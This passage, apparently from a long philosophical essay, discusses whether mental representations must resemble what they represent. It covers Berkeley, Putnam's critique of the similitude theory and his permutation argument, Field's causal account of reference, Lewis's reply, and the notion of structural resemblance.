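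Berkeley had been more careful in the *Treatise*. In section 15 he admits that this method of arguing proves only that our senses don't tell us an outward object's true extension or colour, not that it has none. He is surely right, since if several appearances conflict, they can't all match the object, but one of them might. You and the mite may not even disagree, because how large a thing looks depends on who is looking and from where, and you could both accept that the foot is a tenth as long as the mite.

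The admission counts equally against the familiar arguments about colour and heat. The variation shows that size and colour are in the same position, but leaves open whether both are in the body or neither is. Berkeley says it is his earlier arguments that prove neither could exist in an unperceiving thing, and those arguments depend heavily on the likeness principle.

### Two ways out

Someone who accepts the likeness principle has two ways to avoid the conclusion that our ideas fail to represent bodies. One is to deny that bodies are made of matter, as Berkeley does. An apple, he says, is a certain colour, taste, smell, shape and texture that people have found together and given one name. Reinhardt Grossmann, in *The Fourth Way*, identifies two theses in this position: that shape is as much a sensation in the mind as colour is, and that the things we perceive are only bundles of such qualities.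 On this view the whole apple is in the mind, so an idea can easily resemble it. Your memory of an apple is like the apple you saw because both are made of ideas. The drawback is that an apple in an empty room exists only if some other mind, such as God's, perceives it.

The other way to resist the argument is to deny that ideas represent only by resembling. Locke had more or less done this for colour, since he thought that an idea of white stands for whatever regularly causes it. If an idea of a table stands for tables in the same way, it can do so whether or not it resembles them, and the argument gives us no reason to doubt that material tables exist.

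This doesn't answer everything Berkeley said against matter. In section 20 he imagines a mind that has exactly your sensations, in the same order, without any bodies to cause them. It would have all the reasons you have for believing in bodies. Berkeley's point is about what we can know, and someone who explains representation by causes still has to deal with it.

### Putnam's three-foot table

Putnam chose the second way out. He tells the story in chapter 3 of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), where he calls the old assumption the similitude theory of reference. Reference is the relation between a representation and the thing it is about. In the traditional version of the theory, which later philosophers attributed to Aristotle, a mental image shares its object's form. Putnam treats this as literal similarity.

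On Putnam's reading, Locke kept the similitude theory for shape and motion but gave it up for colour. In modern terms, a piece of cloth is red because it has a structure that absorbs some wavelengths of light and reflects others. Nothing in your mind has that structure when you see the cloth or have a red after-image, so the red of the cloth and the red of the after-image aren't the same property.

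Putnam then turns to length. Suppose you have a clear view of a table that is three feet long. Putnam thinks it is obviously absurd to ask whether your mental image of the table is also three feet long. You can't put a ruler against a mental image, so it has no length in feet. Whatever length it seems to have must be as different from physical length as a sensation of red is from the structure of red cloth.

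Putnam presents this as Berkeley's point and appeals to the variation between perceivers, since it would be just as silly to ask whether the table is as long as your image or as long as mine. But the example works better without the variation. If the table looked the same to everyone from everywhere, it would still be absurd to look for an image three feet long. So Berkeley's admission in section 15 doesn't weaken Putnam's example, because Putnam is denying that any appearance has the right kind of length, not asking which one has the right length.

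Even so, the example counts only against property resemblance. If a six-foot rug lies beside the three-foot table at the same distance, it will take up about twice as much of your view, so the apparent lengths will have roughly the same ratio as the real ones. A set of mental images can therefore preserve the pattern of lengths in the room, even though a mental image can't be three feet long.

### Similarity is too easy to find

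Putnam also has an argument against similitude that doesn't depend on mental images. Everything is similar to everything else in countless respects, as Goodman had argued before him. For example, Putnam's sensation of the typewriter he is using is similar to a quarter in his pocket in that both exist in the twentieth century, both result partly from things he did earlier, and he can describe both in English. So if an idea referred to whatever it resembled in some respect, it would refer to everything.

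Putnam uses an example from Wittgenstein to argue that similarity can't be the basic mechanism of reference, even if we try to specify which respect of similarity counts. Suppose someone attends to a sensation and decides to use the sign "E" for all sensations similar to it. Everything is similar to the sensation in some respect, so his decision doesn't determine what "E" refers to unless he has a particular respect in mind. If he does, he can already think about that respect, and we need to explain how. He might say that he means the respect in which two other sensations are alike, but those two are also alike in countless respects, so he would have to specify again, and so on without end.

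Read literally, Putnam's claim that a sensation is like a coin contradicts Berkeley's likeness principle, that nothing but an idea is like an idea. But Berkeley needs only the weaker claim that an idea resembles nothing but ideas in the respects that matter, such as having a certain colour or length. Together, the two arguments create a problem for the similitude theory. If any respect will do, every idea represents everything, but if an idea must have the same physical length as the thing it represents, hardly any idea represents anything. A requirement between these two might work, but something other than similarity has to select it.

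David Lewis, replying to a related argument of Putnam's, said roughly that some classifications are objectively more important than others. If the same is true of the respects in which things resemble each other, that helps exclude silly ones such as existing in the twentieth century. But it doesn't tell us whether a particular idea is about length, temperature or electric charge, which are all respectable properties.

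A more promising reply is that nobody needs to *think* of the respect. In the workshop, the circuit that picks out the highest voltage responds to voltage and ignores the colour of the wires. The way it is built makes voltage the respect that counts, and the circuit doesn't need an idea of voltage, so the regress never starts. This seems right, but it gives up the claim that similarity is the basic mechanism, because the causes at work in the circuit now do part of the job. The argument therefore does serious damage to the claim that resemblance is sufficient for representation, but much less to the claim that it helps to settle what a representation is about. (The mathematician Max Newman had found a comparable problem for bare structure in 1928.)

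### Putnam's Kant

Putnam turns to Immanuel Kant to explain what we can learn about bodies from our ideas of size if those ideas don't resemble size. Kant, a German philosopher, distinguished in the 1780s between things as they appear to us and things as they are in themselves, which he also called noumena. As a "first approximation", Putnam suggests reading Kant as holding that what Locke said about secondary qualities is true of all qualities. On this reading, whenever we describe a thing, we say that it is such as to affect us in a certain way. We never describe it as it is apart from its effects on creatures with our senses and reason.

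Kant's own words give this some support. In a passage from the *Prolegomena*, included in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Primary and Secondary Qualities in Kant*, he says that people had long accepted that heat, colour and taste belong only to appearances, and that he adds extension, place, shape and impenetrability to the list. According to Putnam, Kant goes further than Berkeley in one way, because he treats sensations just as he treats tables. Berkeley thought that an idea was at least a good likeness of another idea, but Putnam's Kant thinks it makes no sense to ask whether two sensations that you classify as red are alike in themselves, beyond seeming alike to you.

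"All properties are secondary" is only a first approximation because it suggests that there is one unknown object behind each familiar one. Putnam's Kant denies that behind a brown pine chair there is a noumenal chair with one power to look brown to us and another to seem to be made of pine. In his view, when we say that the chair is brown, we attribute a power to the noumenal world as a whole. We are saying that the world is such that a rational being with our senses would describe it by saying that there is a brown chair here.

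For the same reason, Putnam's Kant gives up even an "abstract isomorphism" between our ideas and things in themselves. An isomorphism pairs the members of one set with the members of another so that relations in the first set match relations in the second. The voltages and the rods are isomorphic with respect to the relation "greater than". Now suppose that the three voltages come out of a sealed box, and that the whole mechanism inside produces all three. Then nothing in the box corresponds to any one voltage, so the voltages can't be paired with things inside it. If the noumenal world is like the box, we can't ask whether our ideas have the same order as things in themselves.

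That is a much stronger claim than the three-foot table supports, and it is hard to see how Kant could know it. If we know nothing about things in themselves, we don't know whether there is one for each chair. In the nineteenth century Adolf Trendelenburg similarly objected that Kant had overlooked the possibility that space is both our way of perceiving things and a feature of the things themselves. Kant seems entitled to conclude at most that we can't rely on an isomorphism.

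Putnam's interpretation of Kant is controversial in other ways. Kant said that truth is the agreement of knowledge with its object, which sounds like the correspondence theory that Putnam says Kant abandoned. Putnam replies that Kant was only defining the word "truth", and that the "object" is the thing as it appears to us. *Kand and Putnam* finds that the two philosophers agree that we have no access to things as they are in themselves. Grossmann suspects that Kant wasn't very familiar with Berkeley's philosophy. That would count against the historical claim that Kant was responding to Berkeley, but Putnam only needs Kant to have held a view that answers Berkeley.

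The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes point to a bigger difficulty, which is that Kant seems to have kept a distinction between taste and the properties that physics studies. He also wrote that the taste of a wine isn't an objective property of it, even of the wine as it appears, and that attracted iron filings show us a magnetic matter that our senses can't detect. The notes compare Kant's physical properties with a third kind of quality in Locke, the power of one body to change another, as the sun has a power to whiten wax. Such powers are not powers to affect *us*, and they can be entirely independent of minds. If that is the right way to read Kant, "such as to affect us" was the wrong formula.

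### Length, mass and the step to powers

Putnam's example in the chapter is length, but the argument applies to mass as well. A kilogram of sugar feels heavy when you hold it, but the feeling doesn't have a mass of a kilogram. The bag will feel heavier after you have carried it for an hour. In orbit it won't press on your hand at all, although its mass is the same and it takes just as hard a push to get it moving. Mass wasn't on Locke's list of primary qualities, and few people would say that anything in the mind resembles it. If you think of mass using the letter *m* in an equation, the letter is nothing like mass.

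It doesn't follow that size and mass are only powers to affect us. "The idea of size is not like size" compares a representation with a property, while "Size is only a power to affect us" is about the property itself. The workshop's code words show that the first claim doesn't imply the second. "Plum" is nothing like the length of the shortest rod, but that length isn't a power to make people say "plum", since the rod had it before anyone wrote the table.

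Locke's argument about colour, as Wilson and Allen read it, went the other way, from the claim that colours are powers to the conclusion that our ideas of colour don't resemble them. It relied on an explanation of why we see colours that mentions only size, shape and motion. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why things look three feet long that leaves out their length.

Someone could try to fill the gap by claiming that we can know what a property is in itself only through an idea that resembles it. Since no idea resembles size, we would then know size only through its effects on us. This claim is consistent with rejecting similitude as a theory of reference, but someone who denies that reference requires resemblance needs a reason to think that this kind of knowledge does. Even if the claim is true, it concerns only what we know about size. It doesn't show that size is a power to affect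 us, just as a detective's knowing a burglar only from footprints and a broken window doesn't show that the burglar is a power to leave footprints.

Putnam's best defence is that he is talking about what we can *say* about objects, and that the meaning of "three feet long" doesn't go beyond the tests we use for it. But the usual test for length is to put the table next to a ruler, and the alignment of the table's ends with the ruler's marks is a relation between those two objects. We have to look to find out the result, but that is true of every test, including tests for properties that nobody considers secondary.

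### Masses with nobody watching

Mass makes the problem sharper because masses act on one another. Suppose a compressed spring pushes apart two carts, with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂, that are at rest on a smooth track. The forces on them are equal and opposite, and force is mass times acceleration, so *m*₁*a*₁ = *m*₂*a*₂, where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the sizes of their accelerations. If one cart has twice the mass of the other, it accelerates half as much. This would happen even if no one were watching, and the Earth and the Moon were attracting each other long before there were any observers. A mere power to produce sensations doesn't seem able to explain any of this.

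The Moon had the power to affect observers before there were any, just as Locke's porphyry can keep its power to look red all night. But Putnam would need to say more than this, because the Moon's power to look or feel a certain way to people isn't what raises the tides.

A better reply drops the reference to us. Mass can be a power to resist acceleration and to attract other bodies, and we find out about it because some of those bodies are measuring instruments or our own arms. McGinn, in *Dispositions and Perception*, defends something like this for shape. He allows that a thing's objective shape is a disposition, but denies that it is a disposition to produce experiences of shape, so primary qualities don't turn out to be secondary ones. The drawback is that he has to distinguish two kinds of shape and hold that the shapes we see aren't the ones things objectively have. The reply works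 for mass, but it replaces the claim that all properties are powers to affect us with the weaker claim that all properties are powers of some sort.

That claim leads to a further problem, because a power is a power to bring something about. If mass is a power to change how other bodies move, then what mass is depends on what motion is. Motion is change of position, and if position is also only a power, we have to ask what it is a power to do. If every answer mentions another power, it can seem that nothing ever happens. Bertrand Russell raised a similar worry.

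With Locke's colours, the chain stops quickly, because red is a power to cause a sensation and the sensation isn't a power. Putnam's Kant can't easily stop there, because he regards sensations too as things that appear to us. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on Kant describe two demands that might help. The stronger is that every power must rest on some property of its own that isn't a power. The weaker is that there must be some properties of that kind. According to the notes, Kant seems to accept only the weaker demand. The world would then contain something besides powers, although we would never know what it is.

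Someone who doesn't want unknowable properties can say that the regress is harmless. We explain force partly by means of mass and mass partly by means of force, and physicists manage because the laws connect both to things we can measure. Perhaps all properties get their identity from their places in a network like that. This seems coherent, provided the network isn't so symmetrical that two different properties could swap places in it. It is harder to say whether a world could consist of nothing but such a network. But the regress is a problem only for the view that *all* properties are powers, and one can accept the example of the three-foot table without holding that view.

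### What Putnam later gave up

Putnam used his reading of Kant to support his own position, internal realism. On this view, we can sensibly ask what objects the world contains only within a conceptual scheme, and a statement is true if it would be rational to accept it under ideal conditions. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, he adopted this position in 1976, after earlier emphasising that people with different theories can refer to the same things. His main argument against his old view was a different one, which reinterprets what every word refers to while keeping true sentences true. He also used it against Field.

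Critics doubted that the position was really a kind of realism. Michael Devitt, whose reaction PhilPapers lists among the best known, called it a version of idealism in 1983. David Pears, reviewing *Reason, Truth and History* in the London Review of Books, raises a difficulty about how Putnam reached it. We can study how the senses work and build a physical theory of what causes our sensations, but Pears thinks we can't do anything comparable for our concepts as a whole, since we would be using concepts to do it. He agrees that we can't describe the world without using our concepts, but doubts that this makes truth depend on us. That seems fair, since using our concepts to say that the table is three feet long doesn't make its length depend partly on us. The step from ideas to powers has a similar problem.

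Putnam abandoned internal realism around 1990. *Putnam's Internal Realism in Retrospect* (2018) reports that he appears to date the change to a 1990 conference in St Andrews. But Tim Button, reviewing Putnam's posthumous collection *Naturalism, Realism, and Normativity* (2016), finds that the only part Putnam clearly rejected was the claim that truth is an idealised form of justification. Putnam continued to deny that there is one privileged meaning of "object".

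Button discusses two of Putnam's reasons. One concerns the meaning of the statement that a belief *would* be justified under better conditions. Putnam argued that if we understand this statement only by knowing when we are justified in making it, it adds nothing to saying that the belief is justified now. If we understand it some other way, we return to the realism he wanted to avoid. Button thinks this is unfair to the earlier Putnam, who had always insisted that understanding a language is a social matter.

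The other reason, which Button considers excellent, comes from physics. Suppose our best theory implies that nobody could ever survey the whole region of space and time in which there might be intelligent life, and that intelligent life elsewhere is extremely probable. We could still be alone, since improbable things sometimes happen. But nobody would ever be justified in believing that we are, and everyone would have excellent reason to believe the opposite. So the truth can differ from what it would be rational to accept, even in the long run.

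An internal realist can say that the Earth and the Moon attracted each other before there were people, because our best theory implies it. But Putnam also came to think that being able to make such statements isn't enough, and that it matters what we take ourselves to be doing when we make them. If statements about your family after your death were only devices for predicting your own experiences now, he thought, that would violate your deepest convictions about what you mean. The complaint applies at least as strongly to Berkeley, for whom talk about an apple is talk about ideas.

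None of this rescues the similitude theory, which Putnam could reject without being an internal realist, but it does slightly affect the example of the table. Ludwig, in *Putnam sur l'expérience consciente*, explains that in 1994 Putnam revised his argument against realism because it had relied on an unjustified assumption about sensory experience and how it justifies beliefs. By then he held what Wagner (2020), in *Introduction. Sur l'unité de la pensée de Hilary Putnam*, calls natural realism. Roughly, he now thought that when you look at the table you see the table itself, not an inner picture from which you infer it. If there is no inner picture, we can't ask whether it is three feet long. However, Button finds that Putnam's last papers accept qualia, the felt qualities of experience, and suggest that they may be features of brain states. We could then ask which properties those brain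 states share with the table, which is partly an empirical question.

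## Field's case against picture theories and his account of reference

Field develops the causal reply to Berkeley, on which an idea can be about a table without resembling it. His case against picture theories is indirect. He explains how words refer to things without appealing to likeness, and the explanation extends to thoughts if thoughts have parts, as sentences do. If this explanation works, we can reject the similitude theory without adopting internal realism.

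### Realism without a perfect copy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* defines realism as the view that the world is as it is independently of what we think about it. This leaves open what our thoughts are like, so a realist can hold that they copy tables, that they only refer to tables, or neither.

Putnam built much more into the view he attacked as "metaphysical realism". According to *Putnam and Physical Realism*, that view holds that the world consists of a fixed set of mind-independent objects, that exactly one description of it is true and complete, that truth is a correspondence between words or thoughts and things, and that a theory could be ideal by every practical standard and still be false.

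In his 1982 response to Putnam's book, Field rejects the claim that there is one true and complete description of the world. "The concepts we use in describing the world are not inevitable," he writes in a passage the same paper quotes. Other creatures might use predicates we couldn't define in our language, or refer to things in some quite different way, without predicates. This fits well with giving up picture theories. Two languages can refer to different features of the same things and both be right, whereas if describing the world meant copying it, one might expect a single perfect copy.

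Putnam replied that a realist is still committed to one true description of the world. If the world consists of a definite set of individuals with a definite set of properties and relations, we can imagine a language with a name for each individual and a predicate for each property and relation. Nobody could learn this language, but its true sentences would make up a complete theory, unique except for the choice of labels.

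The reply assumes that the world has one definite list of individuals, which Putnam himself gave reasons to doubt. Suppose there are three rods on the workshop shelf. Most people would count three things, but a logician who treats every combination of objects as a further object would count seven: the three rods, the three pairs and the whole bundle. Neither is mistaken. *Putnam and Physical Realism* concludes that realists should give up the definite list but keep the unique, structured, mind-independent world. Putnam thought this would leave them with nothing to say about that world, because so much would depend on the choice of theory. But the longest rod is three metres long on either way of counting, and the paper gives the similar example that the Earth is roughly spherical on any correct theory. Field needs there to be rods for people to refer to, but he doesn't need a definite list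 of everything that exists.

### Why a list doesn't explain reference

In the early 1930s many scientifically minded philosophers avoided the word "true" because they couldn't see how truth fitted into a scientific picture of the world. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski then showed how to define "true" for certain languages without leaving any word about meaning undefined, and many of the doubters changed their minds. Field (1972) argues in *Tarski's Theory of Truth* that Tarski solved only part of the problem. Tarski explained how the truth of a sentence depends on what its simplest parts stand for, but his account of what those parts stand for amounts to a list: "France" denotes France, "Germany" denotes Germany, and so on through the vocabulary.

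Field compares this with chemistry. The valence of an element is a number that roughly determines which other elements it combines with and in what proportions. A chemist in the late nineteenth century could have defined valence by listing each element with its number, +1 for potassium, −2 for sulphur and so on. The list would have been correct, but it would not have explained why potassium has the valence it has. Scientists explained that early in the twentieth century by tracing valence to the structure of atoms. Field adds that a list would make witchcraft scientifically respectable too, provided witches cast only a finite number of spells, because we could define "cast a spell" by listing every witch with her victims.

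The workshop's lookup table is a list of this kind. It pairs "plum" with the one-metre rod but doesn't explain what connects them. Nobody inside a brain can consult a table, so if the brain uses an arbitrary code, something else must connect its states to what they represent.

Field thinks that whatever makes a word refer to something must be physical. As a physicalist, he holds that physical facts can in principle explain all the others, including facts about meaning, and he treats this as a well-supported hypothesis about the world. Suppose a woman has two sons and only one has haemophilia. Geneticists say that one egg contained a gene for the disease and the other didn't, and a physicalist expects to find a physical difference between the eggs that justifies this claim. Similarly, if the German word "Schnee" refers to snow, physical facts must make it do so. If no such facts existed, Field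 thinks we would have to abandon either physicalism or talk of reference, much as biologists reject the idea that two people could share a reincarnated soul.

Physicalism doesn't by itself rule out picture theories, since two things having the same shape is a physical fact. A physicalist could try to explain reference by likeness. The reason to prefer a causal account is that likeness explains reference poorly, as the problems about length, error and identical twins show.

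### A thought about a two-metre rod

Field turned from words to thoughts in *Mental Representation* (1978). Extending his account of truth to thoughts requires the hypothesis that a belief is a relation between a person and a sentence-like state in that person's brain. Supporters of this hypothesis offer it as the best explanation of a range of facts. *Beliefs as Mental Sentences* stresses that they don't claim to be reporting what we ordinarily mean by "belief". "Sentence-like" means only that the state has parts, that the same parts can occur in other states, and that their arrangement matters.

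On this hypothesis, a state is a belief rather than, say, a desire because of how the brain stores and uses it. What the belief is about depends on what the state's parts refer to and how they fit together. Someone who believes that a rod is two metres long and someone who wants it to be that long could have the same internal sentence but use it differently.

Suppose a carpenter measures the middle rod in the workshop and comes to believe that it is two metres long. Her brain now contains a state with two parts, which we can call N and T. N works like a name and T like a predicate. The account then goes as follows:

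1. The state is a belief because of what it does. She relies on it when she builds a rack for the rod, and she would give it up if a second measurement came out differently.
2. N denotes the rod because the rod caused her to start using N. Light from the rod reached her eyes, and she has gone on using N to keep track of what she learns about that rod.
3. T applies to things that are two metres long because of a causal connection between things of that length and her use of T. The connection runs through rulers, tape measures and the people who taught her to use them.
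4. A state of this form is true if and only if there is an object that N denotes and T applies to that object.

So her belief is true if and only if that rod is two metres long. Step 4 applies Field's rule for simple sentences to thoughts, and similar rules cover more complicated ones. The negation of a sentence is true when the sentence isn't, and two sentences joined by "and" form a true sentence when both are true. For "everything is two metres long", Field follows Tarski in treating a variable, *x*, as a temporary name. The sentence is true if "*x* is two metres long" is true whichever object *x* names. With a few such rules and a finite stock of parts, a brain can have indefinitely many thoughts, each with its own conditions for being true.

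None of the four steps uses resemblance. N needn't be long or made of steel, and T needn't be twice the size of the state that applies to one-metre rods. If a different pattern of activity had the same causes and uses as T, it would apply to the same things. The carpenter's states for different lengths might still resemble those lengths by being ordered in the same way, and this might even help her compare rods, but the states' reference wouldn't depend on it.

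The account also explains one kind of error better than likeness did in the case of the badly cut thread. If the carpenter misreads her tape and the rod is really 1.9 metres long, N still denotes that rod and T still applies only to things two metres long. Her belief is false because N determines which rod it is about and T determines what length it attributes to that rod.

This doesn't explain why T applies only to things that are two metres long. If 1.9-metre rods often cause her to use T, a crude causal theory implies that T applies to them too, as with the white wall under the red lamp. A causal connection also doesn't explain what makes part of a thought mean "not", since there are no samples of "not" to cause her to use it. Presumably that part means "not" because of its role in her reasoning. So the account needs more than causes, but neither gap is a reason to add likeness.

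### What sort of causal relation

Field admits that his description of the causal relation is deliberately very vague. He had in mind Saul Kripke's recent proposal that a name refers to a person through a history of use. People who knew Cicero used the name for him, and it passed from speaker to speaker down to us. Words for kinds of things can work similarly. Physicists had evidence caused by muons, a type of subatomic particle, and other people learned the word "muon" from physicists. Field doubts that anyone believes in a purely causal theory, even for names. He thinks only that causes offer a new hope of explaining how words connect with things.

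Kripke's proposal competed with Russell's older theory, on which "Cicero" refers to whoever fits an associated description, such as "the denouncer of Catiline". The words in the description need to refer to something too, so Russell had to end the series of descriptions with basic words for things we are directly acquainted with. Field finds this very implausible. It limits us to what we can define from those basic words. The theory also implies that Cicero must have denounced Catiline if he existed, although historians might discover that he didn't.

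If causes fix reference, two internal states can be exactly alike and refer to different things. Putnam's *Realism and Reason* describes realists as holding that we might all be brains in a vat. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, considers such a brain, which gets its experiences from a computer and has always been cut off from Vienna. On a causal theory, its word "Vienna" refers to the part of the computer program that produces its "Vienna" thoughts, not to the city. Yet the mental image it associates with the word might be just like yours and match the real streets equally well. If the causal theory is right about this brain, an internal state can resemble a thing without being about it.

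### Cats and cherries

Putnam's main argument against all this is that we can change what every word refers to without changing which sentences are true. Suppose the world contains only a cat, a mat, a cherry and a tree, with the cat on the mat and the cherry on the tree. Suppose we then swap what our words refer to, so that "cat" refers to the cherry and "cherry" to the cat, while "mat" refers to the tree and "tree" to the mat.

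| Expression | Ordinary reference | Reference after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| "the cat" | the cat | the cherry |
| "the cherry" | the cherry | the cat |
| "the mat" | the mat | the tree |
| "the tree" | the tree | the mat |
| "is on" | cat on mat, cherry on tree | the same two pairs |
| "is heavier than" (heaviest first) | tree, cat, mat, cherry | mat, cherry, tree, cat |

"The cat" now refers to the cherry and "the mat" refers to the tree. "The cat is on the mat" was true because the cat is on the mat, and it is still true because the cherry is on the tree. "The cat is heavier than the mat" was also true, and it stays true because the cherry comes before the tree in the new order. "The cherry is heavier than the cat" was false and stays false.

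The method works for any permutation, or exchange, of any collection of objects. Let π(*a*) be the object that takes the place of *a*. If a name used to denote *a*, it now denotes π(*a*), and if a predicate used to apply to *a*, it now applies to π(*a*). By Field's rule, a simple sentence is true when the predicate applies to what the name denotes. The new predicate applies to π(*a*) exactly when the old one applied to *a*, so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built with "not" and "and" also keep their truth values, which depend only on those of simpler sentences. The same holds for sentences with "every", because the permutation only rearranges the same objects.

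Putnam's own example in *Reason, Truth and History* is more ingenious, because it also covers ways the world might have been. He reinterprets "A cat is on a mat" by considering three cases:

- If some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees.
- If some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their usual reference.
- If no cat is on a mat, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to quarks, which are particles far too small for a cherry to sit on.

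The sentence then has its usual truth value in every case. In the actual world, where there are cats on mats and cherries on trees, "cat" applies to cherries. So even if we knew whether a sentence would be true in each possible situation, we still wouldn't know what its words refer to.

Jody Azzouni points out that Putnam always introduces these arguments by discussing "operational" and "theoretical" constraints on reference. Roughly, operational constraints connect whole sentences with tests and observations, and theoretical constraints require certain sentences to come out true. Neither settles what words refer to, because both apply to whole sentences, whose truth values the permutation doesn't change.

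Field can accept everything up to this point. He objected that Tarski's rules for working out the truth of sentences from their parts don't explain what the simplest parts refer to, and the permutation clearly shows the same problem. He would use causes to explain reference. Cats cause us to use the word "cat" and cherries don't, so "cat" refers to cats.

Putnam replies that "cause" is also a word, so we can reinterpret it along with the others. Suppose "cause" stands for a relation that cherries bear to our uses of "cat". Then "Cats cause us to use the word 'cat'" is still true, even though "cats" refers to cherries. A theory about how causes fix reference is just more theory, and the permutation works on it too.

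### Lewis's reply

Lewis, who credits the point to Devitt among others, answers that this confuses a constraint with a description of it. The causal theorist requires that what "cat" refers to actually cause us to use "cat", not merely that the sentence "Cats cause us to use the word 'cat'" come out true on some interpretation. Cherries don't cause us to use "cat", so the permuted interpretation fails, whatever sentences it makes true.

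The sensor in the workshop produces 0.4 volts in response to the middle rod because of how it is wired. If you decide that "sensor" on the wiring diagram will mean the ceiling lamp, you don't change the wiring. In the same way, if causes connect the carpenter's thought with the rod, they did so before she or anyone else had a theory of reference, and they would go on doing so even if everyone believed the wrong theory.

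Lewis explains why the reply can still seem like cheating. Whenever a causal theorist states the constraint, Putnam can ask what makes the words in that statement refer. If the causal theorist repeats the earlier answer, she seems to beg the question, and any new answer invites the same question again. No answer could end a debate under those rules, but this doesn't show that the causal theorist's answer is false, since a correct theory of reference would face the same challenge.

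Lewis's reply seems to succeed against the claim that a causal constraint is just more theory. Putnam could resist it only by insisting that words refer as they do because we have stipulated it. Lewis regards the paradox as a good reason not to believe that. He thinks our thoughts don't settle what we refer to, or even how reference gets settled. The idea that we fix reference entirely ourselves has little appeal for thoughts anyway, because we would need thoughts before we could stipulate anything.

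### Too many causes

This reply does not answer another of Putnam's objections. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the existence of many possible reference relations as central to his criticism of realism. A thought has many causes, and Field needs to say which of them it refers to. The teaching handout *Putnam's paradox* (2025) uses the example of horses. You may be able to refer to horses because you have met some or because you rely on an expert who has, but in either case something has to make that causal chain the right one.

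The rod is one cause of the carpenter's N, but so are the light from the rod, the pattern on her retina, the lamp overhead and the factory that made the steel. Lewis's distinction doesn't help to choose among them, because the physical relations connecting them with N all actually obtain. There are also artificial relations, such as the one between "cat" and cherries, which holds because the permutation replaces something that causes us to say "cat" with a cherry.

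Field's remarks about why we want a notion of truth suggest part of an answer. Suppose a friend returns from Alabama and says there was a foot of snow. You wouldn't have expected it, but your friend knows snow when he sees it and has no reason to lie, so you conclude that there probably was. Field suspects that we first developed the notion of truth for inferences like this one, from what people say to how things are. If "snow" referred to patterns on your friend's retinas, you would learn only about his eyes from his true report. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether the rod will fit in a van can use the carpenter's belief if it is about the rod, but not if it is about the lamp.

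This favours the rod, but it doesn't explain in physical terms why one relation is reference and the others are not. Field said in 1972 that the theory still had to be found. A critic can fairly say that "largely causal" names a research programme. Field's comparison with valence shows why he thought that acceptable. Chemists used valence successfully long before anyone could explain it.

Lewis himself looked for the extra constraint mainly in the things referred to, rather than in causes. He thought that descriptions in causal terms usually do as much as a genuinely causal theory. Some classes, such as the class of silver things, reflect real similarities, but most possible classes are jumbles. He gives the example of an object composed of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. We can refer to this object, as his description does, but it is a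 poor candidate for reference compared with a sparrow. For Lewis, the right interpretation of a language is the one that best combines making its users' theory true with giving its words good candidates to refer to.

In the small world of four objects, cherries are about as good a candidate as cats for what "cat" refers to, and "is on" refers to the same pairs before and after the exchange, so the problem isn't visible in either word. It is visible in "is heavier than", which after the exchange stands for the order mat, cherry, tree, cat. That isn't an order of weight or of anything else that matters to how the objects behave. A causal theorist probably needs some of this too, because the relation that connects "cat" with cherries is an artificial combination of a real causal relation and an arbitrary exchange.

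Lewis's proposal doesn't make reference perfectly definite, and he doesn't think it should. He mentions Field's example of Newton's use of "mass". Physicists after Einstein distinguished a body's mass at rest from a quantity that increases with its speed. The two are practically equal at everyday speeds, and perhaps nothing about Newton's usage favoured one over the other. A realist can accept that reference is indefinite between two closely related quantities, which is much less serious than its being indefinite between cats and cherries.

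The dispute continues. In 1997, Bas van Fraassen argued that the paradox dissolves because we can specify a mapping from our words to things only in our own language, where "cat" refers to cats. In 2018, Shamik Dasgupta challenged Lewis's appeal to real similarities. People could describe the world using concepts that look like jumbles to us and value them as highly as we value ours, and Dasgupta asks what makes our way of describing things more objective than theirs. Lewis's defenders reply that a proper understanding of objectivity removes the difficulty.

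Even if Putnam is right that causes can't fix reference, that doesn't support a picture theory. After the exchange, the words match the four objects, relation for relation, as well as they did before, provided "is heavier than" can stand for the jumbled order. So a likeness between the patterns of words and things can't by itself make "cat" refer to cats. The likeness would have to be in relations that something had already singled out.

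## Structural resemblance: sharing a pattern of relations

Field explains reference without any likeness between thoughts and things, but many psychologists and philosophers still think one kind of likeness matters, namely a shared pattern of relations. An example is the order that the workshop's voltages share with its rods. Mathematicians have an exact definition of this kind of match, which shows why the idea seems a good answer to Berkeley and what is wrong with its simplest version.

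### When vehicles preserve a structure

Take a set of vehicles and a rule *f* that assigns a thing to each of them. Let *R* be a relation that can hold between two vehicles, and *S* a relation that can hold between two things. The vehicles preserve the structure of the things, as far as *R* and *S* are concerned, if this is true of every pair of vehicles *v* and *w*:

*R*(*v*, *w*) holds exactly when *S*(*f*(*v*), *f*(*w*)) holds.

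On a map, *f* assigns a town to each dot. *R* could be "is within a centimetre of" and *S* could be "is within ten kilometres of". Both relations concern distance, but the definition doesn't require *R* and *S* to be the same sort of relation, as Williams stresses in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025).

If *f* pairs vehicles and things one to one with none left over, the match is an isomorphism. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, uses the looser notion of a homomorphism, which lets two vehicles stand for the same thing. Mathematicians often use "homomorphism" for a still weaker condition, which requires only that *S* hold whenever *R* does. A bus map that leaves out some routes meets this weaker condition, because every line on it corresponds to a real route, but it fails the full definition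 because some pairs of stops have a route between them that the map doesn't show.

The workshop's voltages pass the test if *R* is "higher than" and *S* is "longer than". There are nine ordered pairs of voltages, including each voltage paired with itself. "Higher than" holds for three of them, and "longer than" holds for the three corresponding pairs of rods and no others. But if a second meter gives 0.41 volts for the middle rod and the workshop keeps both readings, the match fails, because 0.41 is higher than 0.4 but the middle rod isn't longer than itself. The workshop can restore the match by taking *R* to be "higher by at least 0.1 volts".

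The definition extends to relations among three things, such as two rods together being as long as a third. The square roots of the voltages add up as the lengths do, though the voltages themselves don't. If we define *R* to hold among three voltages when the square roots of two of them sum to the square root of the third, *R* matches the relation among the rods exactly. So whether a set of vehicles preserves a structure depends on which relation among the vehicles you pick.

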